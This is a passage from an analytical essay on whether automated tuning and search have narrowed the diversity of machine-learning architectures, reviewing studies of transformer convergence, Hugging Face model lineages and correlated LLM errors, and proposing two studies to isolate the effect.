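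Some of the increase comes from how Ren and colleagues defined the areas. "Transformer" is one of the seven areas, and a repository can belong to several, so the modules of a language model tagged as a transformer count as used in two areas. The overlap between vision and language avoids this problem, and it grew more modestly, from 4.7% of modules in 2017 to 9.0% in 2023. The number of clusters of modules that people use together also increased, so variety grew while the areas became more alike.

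### Families of released models

The number of released models is a poor measure of their variety. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced which models were made from which others among 1.86 million on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. One language model from IBM had 146 recorded descendants, made by further training or by compressing the weights. These changes do not normally alter the architecture, so the 147 models add about as much architectural variety as one.

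Laufer and colleagues found that two models adapted from the same parent resemble each other more than either resembles the parent, which suggests that developers change models in similar directions. For example, descendants tend to support fewer languages than their ancestors and drift towards English. However, the comparison uses the models' labels and descriptions rather than their structure or behaviour. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026), which studies the same collection, counts 3.02 million recorded links between parent and child models.

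Two surveys examine the structure of recent large language models. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) covers 59 releases from 14 families, up to September 2026, and classifies the 58 whose designs are public by how they use *attention*, the part of a transformer that lets it look up any earlier word. A hybrid model combines several methods, such as full attention in some layers and a compressed running summary of the text in the others.

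| Period | Releases | Hybrids |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–2023 | 6 | 0 |
| 2024–2025 | 25 | 9 |
| 2026, to September | 27 | 17 |

The survey concludes that designs are diversifying, but it covers only releases chosen to represent the main families, and it starts from only six. Stirling's D is 0 in the first period and 0.23 in both later periods if "hybrid" and "not hybrid" are treated as two kinds at a distance of 1. By this crude measure, diversity rose and then levelled off, and it will fall if nearly everyone adopts hybrids. All eleven leading open models that the survey compares still use attention to look up individual words in at least some layers.

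The hybrids are also fairly similar to each other. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports a census of 140 architectures released between July 2023 and May 2026, including 61 in which only some layers use full attention. In 57% of those 61, between one in twelve and one in four layers use full attention. That is 3.4 times as many as an even spread would give, although the researchers chose the limits of this band after looking at the data. New designs are still appearing, but many are small variations on the same design.

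### Models that make the same mistakes

Similar models may also fail in similar ways. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two language models that both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly had picked the same wrong answer. On a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

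The random baseline is too low because some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so even models with nothing in common would often choose the same ones. Comparing pairs of models is more informative. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing an architecture raised agreement by 7.6 percentage points and sharing a developer raised it by 6.6, but two models of average accuracy with neither in common agreed about 40% of the time. More accurate models also agreed more. Most of the similarity therefore comes from something else, such as overlapping training data or the questions themselves, and more varied architectures might not reduce it much.

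*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports larger numbers for forecasting. On 568 questions about future events, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations between 0.74 and 0.82, while human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. Such correlations can be misleading because all the forecasters' errors depend on the same outcome. Suppose two forecasters independently predict coin flips, and their predictions scatter around 50% with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The outcome has a variance of 0.25 and each forecaster's scatter adds 0.04, so their errors have a correlation of 0.25/0.29, or 0.86, even though their predictions are unrelated. The contrast with human forecasters is suggestive only if the humans answered comparable questions.

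### Other explanations for convergence

Convergence has several possible causes besides search, and each would leave a different pattern.

| Cause | Pattern it would leave |
|---|---|
| Automated search | Fields that search more narrow sooner, and a neglected design catches up when it gets an equal tuning budget |
| Hardware | A neglected design learns as much from each example but takes longer, and another kind of chip changes the ranking |
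| Cost of compute | Research narrows most where a training run is expensive, however people choose the settings |
| Shared pretrained models | Models adapted from others are alike, while models trained from scratch remain varied |
| Common benchmarks | The winning design changes with the test, even when every method gets the same tuning |
| Transformers work better | Their lead survives equal tuning, other chips and other tests |

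The hardware explanation is well known by the title of Hooker (2020), *The Hardware Lottery*, which uses the phrase for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Deep learning is the standard example. Many of its main ideas date from the 1950s and 1980s but became practical only in the 2010s, partly thanks to graphics processors developed for video games. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that the same thing could happen again, since chips designed for transformers may push aside diffusion-based language models.

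These historical examples are a warning, but they don't measure how much hardware has narrowed the field. The pattern does occur, though. When Akhtar and colleagues compared training algorithms on small language models, Muon did better than AdamW given the same amount of data but worse given the same amount of time. Better code might reverse that result, so which algorithm wins can depend on software as well as hardware.

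There is more evidence on the cost of compute. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, industry produced over 90% of notable AI models in 2025. *ArchSpace* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,919 papers on language model architectures published since November 2023. Papers written only by universities and independent researchers made up about a third of the total but received less than 10% of the citations. The survey counted a paper as industrial if even one author belonged to a company, a government body or a nonprofit institute, so the gap is not purely between companies and universities. It also did not adjust citations for a paper's age.

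Wang and colleagues built a public platform for testing new architectures. Anyone with a new design trains it at five compute budgets and compares the results with tuned baselines that the platform supplies. The option that uses the least computation trains one model at each budget with the baseline's settings. The most thorough option tries four to six model sizes at each budget and a grid of 16 combinations of learning rate and batch size for each size, which takes 64 to 96 times as much computation.

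Borrowing the baseline's settings is fair to a design that resembles the baseline, so it is mainly unusual networks that need the full search. But borrowing would have done little harm between the platform's two baselines, even though they handle earlier text in different ways, because their predicted best learning rates were within about 10% of each other at every budget. Both are hybrids, however, with one full-attention layer in every four.

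Many models on Hugging Face look alike because most people who adapt a shared pretrained model keep its structure. Pretrained models explain less of the similarity in research code. Ren and colleagues found that only 7.6% of the repositories they studied load a pretrained model directly, and they conclude that developers often prefer to copy the code and modify it. Copying code would spread an architecture even if everyone trained from scratch.

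Koch and Peterson's account of benchmarks, in which shared tests reward small advances on proven methods, also fits the rise of deep learning. Wang and colleagues give a small example of how the choice of test can change the winner, though only among settings for a single architecture. They trained it with several combinations of learning rate and batch size. On each of seven other benchmarks, at least one of two close rivals did better than the combination with the lowest validation error. The differences were small, and several scores were close to chance.

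The simplest explanation is that transformers work better. *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (2026) lists 14 features of neural networks that different research groups invented at least three times. It counts five inventions of attention, or four if the inventors must come from different application areas and share no authors. This gives some support to the explanation, because repeated invention suggests that a feature is useful and not merely fashionable. But the list draws on only about 20 major research groups, which read each other's work, so the inventions may not have been independent.

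*Physics of Language Models* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that the ranking of architectures is settled. It compares transformers with their main rivals on artificial tasks, which let researchers control exactly what a model must learn. Adding one small type of layer drastically changed the comparison and let models reason two to four times as deeply. An architecture's reputation may therefore depend on which such details its supporters have already found. The success of hybrids also suggests that a pure transformer was not the best design even for language. But every leading open model still uses attention, despite years of work on replacements by well-funded companies, so attention is probably worth keeping in language models. This says little about tabular data, where tuned decision trees still compete with neural networks.

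### How much of the change search can explain

None of these studies compares papers by how their authors tuned their models, so none can separate the effect of automated search from other influences. The dates also give little evidence of whether search widens or narrows research, because other major changes happened at the same time. Random search and Bayesian optimisation reached a wide audience in 2012, just before the diversity of topics rose, but deep learning also took off that year. Architecture search became popular in 2017, when that diversity stopped rising, which was also the year the transformer was introduced.

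Automated search is unlikely to have been a main cause of the convergence up to the early 2020s. Most conference authors who answered a 2020 survey still tuned by hand or with small grids, so sophisticated search was uncommon when the diversity of topics levelled off. Architecture search also played no part in the rise of the transformer.

Years of manual tuning could have reinforced any loss of diversity by giving established methods an advantage over new ones, as AdamW's long dominance among training algorithms suggests. Today's search tools may also have a different effect from earlier ones. Independent runs of the same research agent can settle into different groups of ideas, while agents that see each other's scores tend to converge. Research agents became popular only in 2026, and existing measurements stop too early to show which tendency is stronger in published work.

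A simple comparison of papers that used automated search with papers that did not would be hard to interpret, because people choose to search when trials take little compute and the benchmark is well established. *When AI Meets Science* (2026) makes a similar comparison for the use of AI across the sciences. In most fields, the share of papers in the five most popular topics was about 20 percentage points higher among papers that used AI methods than among the rest. AI may have drawn scientists towards those topics, or scientists may have used AI on them because they already had plenty of data.

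### Two studies that could isolate the effect

One possible study would compare fields before and after cheap search tools arrived. Researchers would choose a group of fields where a tool became easy to use early, perhaps because somebody built it into the software those fields rely on, and similar fields where this happened a few years later. They would draw a random sample of papers from each year, record the kind of model that each paper proposes and how its authors tuned it, and calculate Stirling's D with distances fixed in advance. The estimate of the effect would be

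(D after − D before) in the early fields − (D after − D before) in the late fields.

Suppose that D falls from 0.22 to 0.15 in the early fields and from 0.21 to 0.18 in the late ones. The drops are 0.07 and 0.03, so the estimated effect of the tool is −0.04. Subtracting removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a general enthusiasm for transformers. The estimate is valid only if D had been changing at the same rate in both groups beforehand. The fields should also have similar training costs, because otherwise the tool would arrive first where trials are cheap and the comparison would mix the effects of search and cost.

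The second study would be an experiment. A funder would collect proposals for unusual methods and choose half of them at random. An independent team would tune each chosen method and its baseline with the same number of trials, and publish the results whatever they were. The other half would get no such help. Two years later, the funder would count the methods in each half that another research group had built on.

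The experiment would not have to be enormous. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of methods that other groups take up without and with the tuning, the usual formula for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, gives

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

methods in each half. If tuning raised the share from 20% to 35%, n would be about 135, or 270 methods altogether. If it raised the share only to 25%, the experiment would need about 1,090 in each half.

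Wang and colleagues' platform already has some of what this would require. It provides tuned baselines for language models and asks contributors to publish failed trials and the choices they made during the search. It does not pay for the thorough option, which unusual designs need most, but a funder could cover that cost for a random half of the submissions.

The experiment would show what happens when someone deliberately gives neglected methods equal tuning. The comparison between fields would still be needed to show what researchers do on their own when trials take less compute.
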